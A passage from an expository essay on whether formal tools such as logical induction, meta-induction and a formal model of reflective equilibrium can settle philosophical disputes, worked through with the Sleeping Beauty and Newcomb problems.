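Philosophers can use logic without first defining philosophy, since much of their work is working out what follows from given assumptions. For example, they can ask how the two answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem change if the experimenters wake Beauty more often after tails.

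| Wakings after tails | Thirder, on waking | Thirder, told it is Monday | Halfer, on waking | Halfer, told it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 | 1/2 | 1/2 | about 0.999999 |

In the case in the last row, a thirder who wakes up is almost certain that a fair coin landed tails. A halfer who learns that it is Monday is almost certain that the coin landed heads, or that it will if nobody has tossed it yet. Some people have changed their minds because of consequences like these.

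Every entry in the table is a logical fact about a set of assumptions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program writes out one such provable statement a day, a logical inductor's probability for the day's statement approaches 1. The entries in the table are easy to prove, but the theorem also applies to statements with extremely long proofs. An inductor could also learn to detect that a set of attractive principles was inconsistent well before anyone found the contradiction. That would be useful to philosophers, and the sceptic's third premise leaves it out.

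However, the table doesn't show which consequence is worse. Someone might reply that there is no disagreement to settle, because the two sides are answering different questions. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggests that most philosophical paradoxes have a hidden ambiguity of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, people might be asking which act is most useful in the situation or which act the most useful general procedure would select. In Sleeping Beauty, they might be asking what share of wakings follow heads or what share of runs of the experiment do.

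If the problem is only about these two frequencies, each question has a provable answer, and a logical inductor can handle both. But Elga and Lewis each understood both frequencies and still thought there was something Beauty ought to believe. They may have been wrong, but that would be a philosophical discovery, and nobody has a formal proof of it. The third premise still stands for claims of this sort, which remain unsettled even after everyone accepts the logic.

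### New symbols and new concepts

Beauty's question contains two words that cause trouble for a formal language: "today" and "ought".

A logical inductor assigns prices to sentences whose truth doesn't change from day to day. The truth of "Today is Monday" does change, but we can try numbering the wakings instead. Suppose binary digits far out in π stand in for the coin tosses, and no efficient method predicts them. One program lists a sentence for every run, starting with "the coin of run 1 landed heads". Another lists a sentence for every waking, starting with "waking 1 belongs to a heads run". A logical inductor's prices approach 1/2 for the sentences about runs and 1/3 for the sentences about wakings.

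So the inductor gives both answers, but to different questions, and neither question is exactly the one Beauty faces. She doesn't know which of her wakings this is. An inductor is never in her situation, because it computes its prices for a numbered day and never loses its records.

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a related difficulty about counting. In their example, a list of sentences is divided into clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain remote digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. Someone who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of one half. But when a cluster of a billion sentences turns out true, her record will look very poor, although she did nothing wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore test her only on guesses far enough apart that she could have learned the earlier answers in between.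 The size of a cluster in their example doesn't depend on the digit, so the right probability is one half whether we count sentences or clusters. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, wakings also come in clusters, but tails produces larger clusters than heads. Spacing out the tests doesn't settle whether to draw them from the wakings or from the runs of the experiment.

"Ought" raises a different problem, but we can add it to the language as a new symbol, so the first premise is less restrictive here than it sounds. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that starts with pure logic and one spare symbol for a relation between two things. Set theory describes the relation "is a member of" with infinitely many axioms. If the inductor treated these axioms as independent and gave each a probability of 1/2, the first ten together would have probability 1/1024, and all of them together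 would have probability 0. But for any consistent list of axioms that a program can write out, a logical inductor's limit probability for the first n together stays above some fixed positive number, however large n becomes. The inductor therefore doesn't rule out theories that nobody has stated yet, including consistent theories of what Beauty ought to believe.

A logical inductor can leave room for a theory without understanding it. Its algorithm receives only reports such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true" from its deductive process. These reports are enough for it to develop accurate beliefs about arithmetic, because theorems connect arithmetical sentences to one another in many ways. But a new symbol with no axioms has no such connections. We could add the thirder's axioms or the halfer's, but the dispute is about which of them to choose.

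Inventing a concept also seems to involve more than choosing from a set of possible theories. Asvin G.'s *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* uses the word "concept" for anything that reshapes a search, and distinguishes two kinds. An implicit concept changes which moves the searcher tries first, as when a chess player feels that a position is dangerous, while an explicit concept makes new moves available.

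The essay's main example is a plain eight-by-eight board with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Each failed attempt rules out one arrangement and reveals almost nothing about the rest. But if the squares are coloured alternately, as on a chessboard, every domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other, which makes a covering impossible. Asvin G. argues that trying placements more cleverly would never have led to this proof, because counting colours was not among the available moves.

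In another sense, the concept of a square's colour did exist. The colour depends on whether the square's row and column numbers add up to an even number, which arithmetic could always express. People lacked a reason to define it. A logical inductor can use the concept without such a reason, because its traders include every efficient betting strategy, and one of them adds row and column numbers. Suppose that every day a program describes a square board with an even number of squares per side and any two squares missing, and claims that dominoes can cover it. The claim is true exactly when the missing squares differ in colour. The trader that computes colours would profit from any prices that didn't reflect this, so the prices must eventually reflect it.

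Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that inductors "invent" theories only by brute force, trying every efficient way of detecting patterns. They say that logical induction offers much less insight into how to generate a new scientific theory than into how to use old evidence. In Asvin G.'s terms, the inductor's grasp of colouring is implicit. It affects prices without producing a definition that anyone could learn and combine with others. The essay describes some ways machines might come to produce explicit concepts, such as extracting a definition when similar proofs keep recurring, but presents them as research programmes rather than working algorithms.

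So an inductor with a fixed language can still benefit from new mathematical concepts, although it won't explain them to us. Philosophical concepts present a further obstacle. Discussions of Sleeping Beauty rely on the idea of self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The distinction lets us state Elga's and Lewis's arguments exactly and carries over to other puzzles about copying and forgetting, so by most standards it is a good concept. Yet both sides use it and still disagree, whereas nobody who understands the colouring argument goes on looking for a covering. A trader who relied on colour would collect money whenever a proof came in, but one who relied on self-locating belief to bet on what Beauty ought to think would never collect anything.

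### Feedback from people who may be wrong

The second premise, that accuracy depends on truth values from deduction, is too narrow. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework isn't specific to logic. It needs basic events that can be true or false, a language for combining them, and a process that reveals information about them over time. The events could be the bits of a webcam image, in which case the image would settle the trader's bets and the inductor would learn to predict the webcam.

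A logical inductor could also learn from people's judgments. Suppose a panel of philosophers reads one argument a week and announces whether it is good. The inductor could learn to forecast the announcements. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no efficient method will find a lasting bias in such forecasts if each verdict comes in before the next forecast is due. But these forecasts are about the panel. To get beliefs about the arguments, we might enter "argument 12 is good" as a theorem whenever the panel approves of it. Each approval would then permanently count as correct, because the deductive process never withdraws a theorem. If the panel approved of an argument and later of its refutation, the theorems might contradict each other.

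What we need is a way of learning from reports that may be false. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey began to work out how beliefs can change without any new certainty, a position he called radical probabilism. Suppose that a student rereads Elga's argument and becomes more confident that it is sound, going from 50% to 80%. She has not learned any particular sentence for certain. If she gives the thirder view 70% on the assumption that the argument is sound and 40% on the assumption that it isn't, her probability for that view rises from 55% to

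0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

This is Jeffrey's rule, which assumes that the 70% and the 40% stay the same while the student changes her mind about the argument. But as Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, conditional probabilities should sometimes change too, because we may learn something about how a claim is true as well as that it is true. Suppose one person in a seminar has objected to an argument. It was either an expert, whose objections are right 80% of the time, or a beginner, whose objections are right 20% of the time. If both are equally likely, the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed. But if the student half-recognises the voice and is 90% sure it was the expert, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

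Demski uses Jeffrey's view to explain what is new about logical induction. A logical inductor's prices can change without a new theorem on the subject, for example when more traders enter the market. The inductor satisfies the theorems without a rule that derives each day's prices from a list of certain evidence. In this respect it resembles the student rereading Elga. But its input from the deductive process is always certain, so the problem of the fallible panel remains.

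Demski addresses that problem separately in *Learning Normativity*, in connection with training AI systems. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in roughly the sense of "should". He regards norms as the outcome of a complex negotiation between people, which need not amount to maximising any set of values. His main example is language. Children hear many mistakes, and any single correction from a parent or teacher may be wrong, yet they learn to distinguish correct usage from what people happen to say. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal, contrasts it with both learning people's values and imitating their behaviour.

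Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes the difficulty as the lack of a perfect loss function, meaning a formula that correctly scores every possible output. A system that pursues an imperfect score hard enough will exploit the score's errors. Making the system uncertain about the score only moves the problem up a level, because someone must then specify how the system should learn the right one. Demski therefore wants a system that treats feedback at every level as fallible, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. He presents this as a list of requirements and a research agenda, and has no theorem comparable to those about logical inductors.

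Sleeping Beauty shows why such a theorem would be hard to get. If a panel considers many versions of the problem and sides with the thirders nine times in ten, the thirders may be right and the panel right 90% of the time, or the halfers may be right and the panel wrong 90% of the time. Both hypotheses give every recorded verdict the same probability, so the record can't shift the odds between them, however long it gets. To prefer the first hypothesis, the system has to assume that the panel is better than chance.

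That assumption is safe for language, because correct English depends in the end on what English speakers do and accept, so they can't be wrong about most of it. If what Beauty ought to believe is also the outcome of a negotiation between people, a learner could work it out from their fallible verdicts, and the second premise would lose much of its force. But if the answer is independent of what anyone thinks, the verdicts are evidence of unknown quality. The panel's verdict wouldn't help the learner decide which of these is the case, either.

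### Predicting what people would conclude

Logical induction might do better with verdicts that people would reach after long reflection. Suppose someone writes a program that simulates a hundred philosophers, lets them debate Sleeping Beauty for a thousand years and then has them vote. The result of the vote is a mathematical fact, like a remote digit of π. "They vote for one third" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, which deduction can settle if the program finishes. If there were many such programs on different questions, and the votes followed a pattern that an efficient trader could use, a logical inductor would learn to predict the votes long before the simulations ended.

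This gives a philosophical question a formal substitute with a definite truth value, so it avoids all three premises. Some people think the substitute is close to the original question. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* calls an answer to a philosophical question good if it seems intuitive, consistent and simple after sufficient reflection. The commenter would start from a general theory of agents and treat philosophical reasoning as a special case of it. Intuition would be the part of the agent's reasoning that it can't inspect, and simplicity would depend on the agent's starting probabilities. Another commenter replies that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers tend not to converge.

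The predicted vote could be a reason to accept the answer. If the student is undecided between one third and one half, and thinks the simulated philosophers get such questions right 80% of the time, then learning that they vote for one third should make her 80% confident of it. She doesn't have to follow their arguments, just as she can believe an astronomer about the next eclipse without doing the calculations. If two such groups, with independent errors, both voted for one third, her confidence should rise to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

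The inductor predicts the vote, but it doesn't supply the 80%. It might be 99% sure how the vote will go even if the vote has no bearing on the truth. We trust astronomers because they have correctly predicted eclipses that everyone could see. The simulated philosophers have no such record on questions like Beauty's, and two groups with the same education are unlikely to make independent errors.

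A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs because they are closer to what deduction will show. That doesn't justify the same trust in later philosophical beliefs, since a thousand years of debate might bring people closer to the truth or might leave them with whatever view was most persuasive or easiest to teach. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle, on which a person should defer to the beliefs she expects to hold later, has the same weakness when she expects someone to drug her.

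The choice of simulation also matters. Suppose a hundred philosophers trained by thirders would vote for one third, and a hundred trained by halfers would vote for one half. A logical inductor could predict both votes correctly. To get a single answer, someone has to decide who takes part, what counts as a fair debate and when it should end. One commenter makes a similar point about politics, that anyone who proposes a process of reflection for designing a utopia is proposing that process as their utopia.

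Dai asks another commenter how an AI should handle philosophical intuitions when people disagree, when most or all people are wrong, and when a question is so new that nobody has intuitions about it. Predicting the outcome of reflection could help with new questions, because the simulated people would have time to form a view. It could also help with widespread errors if reflection tends to correct them. If people would still disagree after a thousand years of reflection, the prediction would only confirm the disagreement. The commenter expects few such cases, believing that people can't be mistaken when they are certain whether a word applies, and that apparent conflicts usually come from an unclear question.

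The simulation might be more useful if it printed the debate along with the vote. Suppose the philosophers found a consequence of the halfer view that nobody had noticed. The student could check the derivation herself, and she would then change her mind because of the argument, whatever the vote had been. She would still have to judge, by her current standards, whether the consequence was bad enough to give up the view.

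## Judging the standards of reasoning themselves

Anyone who relies on a logical inductor has already accepted a standard of reasoning, the logical induction criterion, under which no efficient trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk. We can't use the inductor's own prices to check whether the standard is good, because they come from a program designed to meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues defend the criterion on the grounds that it rules out exploitable beliefs and that many attractive properties follow from it.

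### The argument from inexploitability

The first argument keeps the idea of the classical Dutch book argument but drops the demand for logical omniscience. It goes roughly like this:

1. If an efficient trader can gain without limit at limited risk, the reasoner's probabilities contain a lasting error that a feasible calculation could detect.
2. A good reasoner does not leave such errors in place forever.
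3. So a good reasoner's probabilities satisfy the criterion.

Suppose a reasoner gives probability 30% to each of a long series of claims, and 80% of them turn out to be true. A trader who pays 30 cents for a ticket on each claim, worth $1 if the claim is true, gains an average of 50 cents per ticket. This profit is only a symptom of the reasoner's poor calibration, which is a problem even if nobody offers her a bet. The argument is therefore less vulnerable to the reply that people can refuse to bet.

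Still, profit is an odd measure of how bad an error is. A trader can make unlimited profit from a one-cent error that recurs for later and later digits of π, but not from a single disastrous error about whether a bridge will stand. Someone who cares more about the bridge also needs another standard.

It is also unclear why a reasoner must avoid being exploitable. Rudolf Carnap, who developed a logic of induction, held that probabilities must define a fair system of bets, and that we know this by intuition. Huber, in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, rejects such requirements. He thinks every norm depends on an aim, as "don't smoke" depends on wanting to avoid lung cancer. On his view, the theorems about logical inductors establish what a reasoner should do if she wants probabilities that no efficient method can keep exploiting, but not that she should want such probabilities.

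The choice of bettors is also contested. A trader counts as efficient if the number of steps it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Some limit is necessary, since protection against every possible bookie would require omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite Scott Aaronson's case that computational complexity theory has to play a role. But the betting argument doesn't single out this limit. The definition includes a trader that takes n^100 steps, which is 10^100 steps on day 10, but excludes one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps, which is only 1,024 on day 10,000. Computer scientists use the definition largely because it is convenient. For example, running one efficient program after another is still efficient.

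The criterion protects a reasoner only against the kind of critic the traders represent, one who could eventually collect on a bet. For philosophy, this is a bigger problem than the traders' speed. A halfer who criticises a thirder's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, isn't pointing to a pattern that the thirder failed to compute.

The argument also starts from a given theory, whose theorems settle the bets. One inductor might learn from Peano arithmetic, and another from Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Both can satisfy the criterion. Most mathematicians would call the added axiom false, but a trader who bet against it in the second inductor's market would lose money, because the theory proves it. People have to choose the theory by standards that the criterion doesn't contain.

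### Many properties from one requirement

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of their seventeen desiderata, computability and approximate inexploitability. Ten more turned out to follow, including calibration, coherence in the limit and self-trust. They count this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, and compare it to the support Bayesian probability theory gets from its many good consequences. The argument has some force, because different people proposed these desiderata for different reasons over several decades, and a requirement tailored to one of them would probably not have produced the rest.

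However, the ten consequences are not independent pieces of evidence. A reasoner loses money if it is badly calibrated or certain of two incompatible claims, so it isn't very surprising that a ban on systematic losses leads to calibration and coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove many of the properties only in the limit, so someone who wanted them sooner may not be satisfied.

The evidence also depends on intuition, which was the source of the list of desiderata. These intuitions can't all be right, because no reasoner can satisfy the whole list. A reasoner that is computable and coherent in the limit can't meet Gaifman's condition, which requires it to become certain of a universal claim as it sees all its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability and coherence and gave up Gaifman's condition, which was sensible because a standard that no program can even approximate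 is of little use to a limited reasoner. But this was a judgment about which intuition mattered more, and philosophers would recognise it as a step towards reflective equilibrium.

Carnap relied on the same sort of evidence. According to Huber, Carnap thought the reasons for accepting the axioms of inductive logic came from intuitive judgments about which inferences are valid. Carnap granted that this looked circular but saw no way to avoid it. He thought it would be hopeless to argue about inductive logic with someone who was "inductively blind", meaning unable to tell good inductive steps from bad ones even in the simplest cases.

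### Using a rule to defend it

We can ask for a further reason after every answer. In *Epistemic Engineering*, Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019) sets out the ancient trilemma that philosophers attribute to Agrippa the Sceptic: we stop at some point without giving a reason, go round in a circle, or never finish.

In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down as a third premise, and then asks why he has to accept the conclusion now. Achilles needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then so is the conclusion,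 and after that a fifth. He can go on adding premises forever without reaching the conclusion.

A common lesson is that following a rule of inference differs from believing a statement about it. Nobody can draw a conclusion from premises without using a rule. In logical induction, proofs need only one rule, modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B). The deductive process applies this rule, so the inductor doesn't first have to assign a high probability to a sentence endorsing it. Likewise, we could add a sentence to the language that stood for "the logical induction criterion is a good standard". The inductor's algorithm would be the same whether it gave that sentence a probability of 0.99 or 0.01.

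David Hume's problem is about circularity in justifying induction, in the ordinary sense of inferring what we haven't observed from what we have. In Huber's version, we want an argument, using only information we have, that induction usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. Deduction can't provide one, because our observations so far are logically compatible with induction failing from tomorrow on. Arguing that induction will keep working because it has worked well in the past is circular, since that argument is itself an induction. In 1976 Susan Haack raised a parallel dilemma for deduction, arguing that a deductive defence of it is circular and an inductive defence is too weak because it shows only that deduction usually works.

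In *My Kind of Reflection*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts this kind of circularity, arguing that it is fine to use induction to judge whether induction will go on working. He considers an AI deciding whether to rewrite the part of itself that performs induction. It would be strange to want the AI to ignore its past experience. He also appeals to E. T. Jaynes's principle that one should use all the information one has. Using a method to examine itself can also improve it. For example, Thor once seemed to many people a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, but what people have since learned about the universe has changed their idea of what counts as simple.

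The obvious objection is that a bad method may approve of itself as well. Wesley Salmon's example from 1957 is counter-induction, which predicts the opposite of what has happened so far. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) puts the two defences side by side:

- Induction has succeeded in the past. So, by induction, it will succeed in the future.
- Counter-induction has failed in the past. So, by counter-induction, it will succeed in the future.

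Both arguments have the same form and true premises, yet their conclusions contradict each other. Counter-induction supports its own use only while it is failing. Suppose a sequence runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the rule is to predict whichever digit has appeared less often so far, or 0 if they are tied. The rule is right every time, so a consistent counter-inductor would have to conclude that the rule is about to fail.

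Yudkowsky agrees that a method deserves no special trust for being reliable by its own standards. If someone draws a map of a city from imagination and makes four copies, the five maps agree with one another but not with the city. He wants accuracy, and expects consistency as a side effect of pursuing it. But every reasoner, including the counter-inductor, has to judge accuracy by her current methods. Yudkowsky admits that he hasn't formalised the difference between his loop and ordinary circular logic. His advice is good for someone whose methods are already decent, since she would be foolish to set them aside while checking them, but it doesn't help her show that they are decent.

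### Different aims for induction and deduction

Huber tries to avoid the circle by defending induction and deduction relative to different aims. His rule of induction accepts "all Fs are G" as long as every F examined so far has been G. He proves deductively that this rule eventually settles on exactly the generalisations that have no counterexample. The proof assumes that the reasoner eventually receives every relevant fact and never forgets one.

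For example, suppose someone checks Goldbach's conjecture for one even number after another. If the conjecture is true, the rule accepts it from the start and never drops it. If it is false, the search reaches a counterexample after finitely many steps, and the rule rejects it from then on. This shows that induction achieves a certain long-run aim, but not that it usually gives true conclusions, which is what Hume asked for.

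Huber then defends deduction by induction. People have checked many arguments that follow the rules of deductive logic and whose premises and conclusions they know to be true or false. None of these arguments led from true premises to a false conclusion, so by the rule of induction, no such argument ever will. Contrary to Haack, Huber concludes that deduction *always* preserves truth, though not that it does so by logical necessity, which would be a different aim.

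Each argument relies on the kind of reasoning that the other defends, though neither assumes its own conclusion. The proof about induction guarantees only that the rule eventually gets each generalisation right, so the rule's current conclusion about deduction could still be wrong. Huber doesn't claim to justify the two kinds of reasoning together, and his arguments don't help someone who doubts both at once.

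### Weighting methods by their record

In 1938 Hans Reichenbach suggested that even if we can't show that induction will succeed, we may be able to show that it will succeed if any method does. He compared someone who uses induction to a fisherman who takes his net to sea without knowing whether there are any fish. But a clairvoyant might correctly predict coin tosses in which nobody else can find a pattern. Reichenbach replied that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's record, but he didn't develop this argument.

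Gerhard Schurz has done so, using results from machine learning. His *meta-induction* applies induction to the success of methods instead of directly to events. In each round, every available method predicts an event with a number between 0 and 1, and then the event occurs. A loss function scores each prediction from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as bad as possible). The learner sees all the predictions before making her own.

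It isn't enough for her to copy the method with the best record. Suppose one method always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, and an adversary makes the opposite of her prediction come true each time. She is wrong in every round, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. She does better by predicting a weighted average. One version gives each method the weight e^(−η × its total loss so far), where η is a positive number that controls how strongly the weights respond to losses. If there are K methods and n rounds, then whatever events occur,

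her total loss ≤ the best method's total loss + (ln K)/η + ηn/8.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights:

1. The sum starts at K. It always stays at least as large as the best method's weight, so its logarithm falls by at most ln K + η × (the best method's total loss).
2. In each round, the logarithm falls by at least η × (the weighted average of the methods' losses) − η²/8, by a standard inequality for losses between 0 and 1.
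3. The loss function is convex, which means that the loss of an average prediction is no greater than the average of the losses. So the learner's own loss is at most the weighted average in step 2.
4. Adding up step 2 over n rounds, comparing the total with step 1 and dividing by η gives the bound.

A larger η makes the first extra term smaller, because the learner abandons poor methods sooner, but it makes the second larger, because she reacts more to luck. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the best choice is η ≈ 0.136, which makes each term about 17. She then loses at most 34 points more than the best method, or about 0.034 per round. In general, with K methods and n rounds, the best η keeps the average shortfall to at most √(ln K / (2n)). For a million methods, this bound is still only about 0.083 after 1,000 rounds, and for ten methods it falls to about 0.0034 after 100,000.

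She can choose η this way only if she knows the number of rounds in advance. Otherwise, she can adjust η as she goes. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* gives a bound of 1.78 × √(ln K / n) for that case, or about 0.085 for ten methods and 1,000 rounds. It also reports that the average shortfall in realistic tests is about 5% of the worst case.

The bound holds whether or not the future resembles the past, so this part of the argument avoids Hume's circle. The argument still uses deduction, so it wouldn't satisfy the Tortoise. The bound also guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the best method available to her, which may be poor.

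Schurz's second step is to observe that inductive methods have so far done much better than their rivals, so meta-induction now favours them. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, thinks this goes a long way towards justifying induction but points out that it requires science to have a very strong record. If science were only slightly ahead, many unscientific methods could together still pull the average far from science's prediction. Even with a strong record, the argument justifies following science only for now, since another method might overtake it later.

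Schurz (2024) replies in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* by developing a version that he says also supports general conclusions. In *Crossing Levels*, Henderson (2023) questions whether the justification for meta-induction carries over to ordinary induction at all.

### How this compares with a market of traders

Logical induction also combines many fallible advisers, by pooling traders in a fund and setting prices that limit the fund's profits. It doesn't assume theorems follow a regular pattern, either. But a method in Schurz's game has to predict every event, while a trader is free to bet only when it estimates that a price is wrong. More importantly, events in Schurz's game settle predictions at once, whereas a trader may wait an unknown number of days for a proof.

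Logical induction also has infinitely many advisers, so it can't give them all the same starting weight. Sterkenburg explains that with unequal weights, the bound for each method replaces K by 1 divided by that method's starting weight. If a method in Schurz's game starts with a weight of 2^−1000 and η = 0.136, the first extra term is about 5,100. Since the learner can lose at most 1,000 points in 1,000 rounds anyway, the bound doesn't restrict how far she can fall behind this method. A learner with infinitely many advisers can therefore have a useful short-run guarantee for the few that start with substantial weights, but not for all of them.

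### When the score is in dispute

Both approaches need a score that applies to every adviser. Traders gain or lose money when the deductive process proves or refutes a sentence, and Schurz's methods need an event and a loss function. Sterkenburg grants that the choice of loss function depends heavily on context. This choice can determine which method has the better record.

Suppose 70% of events are 1s, in no predictable order. One method always predicts 1 and another always predicts 0.7.

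| Prediction | Average distance from the event | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Someone who measures error by distance will prefer the first method, and someone who squares the distance will prefer the second. A meta-inductive learner who uses plain distance will soon put nearly all her weight on the first method. Her squared error will then be about 0.09 higher per round than the second method's, and more rounds won't reduce the gap. The theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that she will do well by the measure she uses.

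Sterkenburg notes that when people score probabilities, they usually require the score to reward a forecaster for reporting her actual probability, as squared distance does. Schurz thinks such scores have an advantage only when the predictions are probabilities. In this dispute, both sides can at least say what kind of prediction they want. It may also be possible to design a learner that does reasonably well by several scores at once, as long as someone can list the scores and all sides agree on what happened.

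Newcomb's problem is harder, because the two sides agree on what happened but not on which choice it supports. Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both. One-boxers compare how much money each group won, and their group won far more. Two-boxers compare each person's winnings with what the other choice would have paid, given what was already in the boxes. By that comparison, each of the 2,000 people would get $1,000 more from taking both boxes than from taking one.

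Another thousand rounds would improve each side's record as measured by its own score. A learner could run meta-induction with either score and get a guarantee, but she would have to choose the score first. To choose between the scores by their track records, she would need a further score to compare those records, and a one-boxer and a two-boxer could disagree about that score too.

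## Reflective equilibrium as a formal model

People who disagree about a score might let the score and their verdicts on particular cases correct each other. Nelson Goodman proposed this kind of mutual correction in 1955 for rules of inference. We justify a rule by its agreement with the inferences we accept, and an inference by its agreement with our rules. When they conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman granted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless. John Rawls applied the idea to theories of justice in 1971 and named it reflective equilibrium, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*

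The student who relied on the frequency of primes near 1,763 could revise her standards in this way. She can't accept her rule's answer of one half now that she knows the number is one less than a square, so she changes the rule to use the narrowest class of numbers for which she knows the frequency of primes. But suppose she also has a hunch that 1,763 is prime. Her rules give no weight to hunches without a track record, and she would rather keep the rules, so she drops the hunch.

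The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular cases to first principles. Judgments are the views someone actually holds, while principles are candidates for representing those views systematically. *Narrow* reflective equilibrium requires only that judgments and principles fit together. *Wide* reflective equilibrium also requires them to fit with background theories, such as a psychological theory of when people's judgments are unreliable.

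### The model

Goodman and Rawls gave no formula for how much a good principle should count against a judgment we are reluctant to give up. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) offers one, mainly to show that the method can be spelled out consistently.

Their model starts with a finite list of sentences on a topic, together with their negations, and a list of valid arguments connecting them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. These may conflict through an argument, but can't include both a sentence and its negation. A *theory* is a set of sentences from the same list, called its principles, and must be consistent with all the arguments. The model scores the combination of commitments and theory on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. Let N be the number of sentences, not counting negations.

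- **Account** is 1 − (D/N)². D adds 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every consequence of the theory on which the person has no view.
- **Systematicity** is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. An empty theory gets 0.
- **Faithfulness** is 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number of *initial* commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

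The total score is a weighted average. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

The person first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest total score. She then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest total score. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. No step can lower the score, and there are finitely many combinations, so the process always stops.

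The process can stop before it reaches the best-scoring combination of theory and commitments, because the agent never changes both in the same step. Beisbart and colleagues call a best-scoring combination a *full* reflective equilibrium if the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

### Five sentences about choice

Newcomb's problem provides a small example. Compare it with a case in which a gene causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, while smoking itself does no harm. The list has five sentences:

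- *Sign*: always choose the act that is the best sign of a good outcome.
- *Cause*: always choose the act that causes the best outcome.
- *One-box*: in Newcomb's problem, take only the closed box.
- *Smoke*: in the gene case, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke.
- *Medicine*: take a harmless medicine that will cure you.

Assume that Sign implies One-box, Medicine and the negation of Smoke, and that Cause implies Smoke, Medicine and the negation of One-box. Sign and Cause therefore exclude each other.

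Suppose someone starts with the three judgments One-box, Smoke and Medicine and has no view about the principles. If she tries Sign as her theory, it contradicts Smoke, which adds 1 to D. It also implies Sign itself and the negation of Cause, which add 0.3 each because she has no view on either. D is then 1.6, and account is 1 − (1.6/5)² ≈ 0.898. Her faithfulness is still 1. The main candidates compare as follows.

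| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign alone, or Cause alone | 0.898 | 1 | 0.964 |
| Medicine alone | 0.840 | 1 | 0.944 |
| One-box, Smoke and Medicine | 0.986 | 0.840 | 0.907 |

Sign and Cause tie, so she picks one at random. Suppose she picks Sign. If she reverses her judgment about smoking and accepts everything else that Sign implies, account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 0.96, for a total of 0.996. Keeping Smoke would give a total of 0.986, so she reverses the judgment, and the process stops. If she had picked Cause, she would have become a two-boxer, also with a total of 0.996.

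If we swap two of the weights, so that faithfulness counts for 0.55 and systematicity for 0.10, the same person takes her three judgments as her theory, rejects both Sign and Cause, and stops at a score of 0.984. Her theory is little more than a list of what she already thought. Another combination scores higher, at 0.986. In it, her theory is Sign and she accepts everything Sign implies, except that she still accepts Smoke. She can't reach this combination without changing her theory and commitments together. It is also inconsistent, so the highest score doesn't always go to a consistent set of views.

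The table shows another weakness, which Freivogel and Cacean (2024) point out in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. Any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, however little it implies. Medicine covers one easy case, yet it counts as no less systematic than Sign.

Revision can take more steps than this. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with seven sentences, in which the person first adopts two principles and brings her commitments into line with them. The fit is then so good that losing a little of it barely matters, because the formula squares the misfit. She therefore drops the second principle for simplicity, and then the commitment it supported.

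### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on those seven sentences. When they started from 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95% of the end points had the best possible score, and three quarters of these were full equilibria. When they used 500 random weightings and four fixed starting sets, the figures were 88% and 65%.

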